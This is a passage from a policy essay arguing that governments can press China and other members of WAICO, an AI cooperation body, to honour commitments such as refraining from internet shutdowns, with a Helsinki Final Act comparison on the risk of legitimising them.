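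WAICO's agenda offers an indirect way to hold governments to their words. SESEC lists implementing the Global Digital Compact among WAICO's priorities, and in that compact governments committed to refrain from internet shutdowns. Iran joined WAICO in the year of its longest shutdown, so another member could ask how Iran will carry out the compact. Before the UN adopted the compact, Russia, Iran and a few other governments tried and failed to add a clause against interference in domestic affairs. They presumably thought the words might matter, but they can also say that they objected at the time.

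### The risk of legitimising the speaker

Caster worries mainly that WAICO can succeed without replacing existing institutions. It can make China's approach seem normal by bringing governments together, training officials and setting standards that its members may then promote elsewhere. He criticises Serbia for lending the organisation legitimacy. By the same reasoning, a minister who praises China's commitment to inclusion in order to test it has helped China even if the test fails.

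American conservatives made a similar objection in 1975, when they accused President Gerald Ford of legitimising Soviet control of eastern Europe. They had a point, because Soviet leaders got the recognition of borders they wanted and regarded the Final Act as a victory. The human rights passages did little to help anyone for the first year or so, until people began to use them.

A government can reduce the risk by making its request without joining WAICO or calling it a success. It should set a date for an answer and publish whatever China replies. Basu thinks developing countries should not have to choose between China's diplomacy and America's unpredictable dealmaking. A government can avoid appearing to choose by making the same request to both.

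The risk of making such a request also depends on who makes it. Orlov went to a labour camp for taking the Helsinki promises seriously, and the activist Cao Shunli died after China detained her on her way to the UN. A nurse in Chengdu who asked in public about accidents in Chinese hospitals would risk far more than a Kenyan delegate, who might face an unpleasant meeting and perhaps lose some of her country's training places. Foreign governments should therefore not wait for the nurse to ask.
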